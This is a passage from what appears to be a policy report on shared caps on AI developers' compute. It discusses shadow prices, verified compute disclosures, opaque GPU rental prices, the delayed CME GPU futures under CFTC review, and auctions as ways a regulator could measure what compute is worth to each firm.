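Requiring the largest firms to play best responses would be less useful under a shared cap. It worked in these experiments because best responses could lead to only one equilibrium. Under a cap of 100, developers A and B are both playing best responses at every division from 50–50 to 100–0. The rule would stop them from deliberately leaving units unused, but it wouldn't determine how they divide the cap. To enforce it, the regulator would also need to know each firm's payoff well enough to calculate its best response.

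The experiments ran between August 2024 and March 2025, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. It isn't clear how using better models would change the results, since the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were worse than GPT-4 at finding the Nash quantity. Each setting also had few runs. Running the same experiment on current models with a cap on total production would be cheap, and would show which equilibria they reach when there are many.

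### What compute disclosures would show

To forecast how real developers would divide a cap, a regulator needs to know what another unit of compute is worth to each of them, and it would help to know how they use the compute they have. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they split their compute between AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company says and that the company has no hidden compute. Lifland wants these disclosures mainly because almost any scheme to slow AI development depends on them.

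The regulator would learn quantities from disclosures, but not shadow prices. If A reported 60 units and B reported 40, the regulator would know how they had divided the cap, but not that their shadow prices were 80 and 20. The exception is a developer that uses less than its limit, because its shadow price must be zero. If SB 27 capped research at 15% of compute and a developer reported 11%, the cap would not currently be affecting it.

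The regulator could also combine disclosures with prices to estimate the value of research whose results nobody sells. A developer that can move its chips freely between research and customers should move them until the last chip is worth the same in both uses, because otherwise it could gain by moving another. Suppose that an hour of the last chip earns $5 from customers and costs $3 to rent. An hour of research on that chip is then worth about $5 too, and if a shared cap prevents the developer from renting more, the cap's shadow price is about $2 an hour.

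However, the $5 must be what the last chip earns, and accounts usually show averages. A developer that earns an average of $5 an hour per chip might have to cut its prices to sell the use of one more chip, and so gain only $2 an hour. And if a separate cap on research stops the developer from moving as many chips from customers to research as it would like, $5 an hour is only a lower bound on what research is worth to it.

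### Rental prices and futures

The other half of this calculation is the rental price of a graphics processor (GPU), and even that is hard to find. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reports that an hour on an H100 GPU has no published price, and that two companies may pay very different rates for the same capacity without knowing it. Companies negotiate most rents in private contracts, according to *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

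A good public rental price would identify the marginal value of compute for any developer that can rent as much as it likes, since it would keep renting until another chip was no longer worth the rent. A developer that a binding cap stops from using more compute values another chip at more than the rent, but a regulator can't tell how much more from the rent alone. If the rent were 10 points a unit and the cap left developer A with 60 units and B with 40, the regulator could infer only that each would pay at least 10 points for another unit.

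Changes in the rent could in principle reveal a developer's whole demand for compute, as A's answers to a coordinator's prices could. But those changes must come from something other than demand, such as a new chip factory. Suppose a research breakthrough raises the amount A wants at a price of zero from 100 to 120 units, and pushes the price from 50 to 70. A's use then rises from 75 to 85. A regulator that looked only at these prices and quantities would wrongly conclude that A buys more compute when the price rises.

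The exchange operator CME Group planned to start trading futures on GPU rents on 5 October 2026, which would have given the market a public reference price. One contract would cover a month's rent of a single H100 chip and another a month's rent of a newer B200, and both would settle in cash against an index from the data firm Silicon Data. The contracts did not launch, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which has to review them, extended its review to 9 November. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the CFTC then decided to take at least another 60 days, so trading is unlikely before early 2027.

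The CFTC's main worries are that rental prices are opaque and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them. 东方财富网's *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026) adds that some people in the industry distrust indexes built on unverified quotes from platforms with little trading. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive had already questioned the length of the review in August, before the first extension, because the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product. A regulator of AI developers would share the CFTC's reasons for caution. If a cloud company that supplies both A and B can move the index, the index is a poor measure of what compute is worth to either of them.

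If the futures do launch, their prices would show what traders expect rents to be at later dates, which could help to test whether a proposed cap would bind. Suppose that lawmakers unexpectedly announced a national cap that would start in a year. If traders thought it would force developers to use less compute, the price of contracts for months after the cap starts should fall on the news, while the price for earlier months might rise as developers hurried to expand. The size of the fall could help to estimate the cap's effect on the industry as a whole, but not whether A or B would cut its use.

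Futures on the price of AI output could supply the missing figure for what customers pay. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that the center proposed such contracts in a filing of 20 October. They would be based on the price of inference tokens, the units of text that models process and companies bill for. A market-wide token price would still be only a rough guide to what a particular developer earns on its last chip.

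Once a cap was in force, the regulator could measure shadow prices more directly by auctioning a small amount of extra room under it. If A had 60 units and B had 40, the next unit would be worth 79 points to A and 19 to B. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each firm would do best to bid its true value, so the regulator would learn both values by releasing one extra unit. The bids would be harder to interpret if A also gained from keeping the unit away from B, because A would then bid more than the compute was worth to it.
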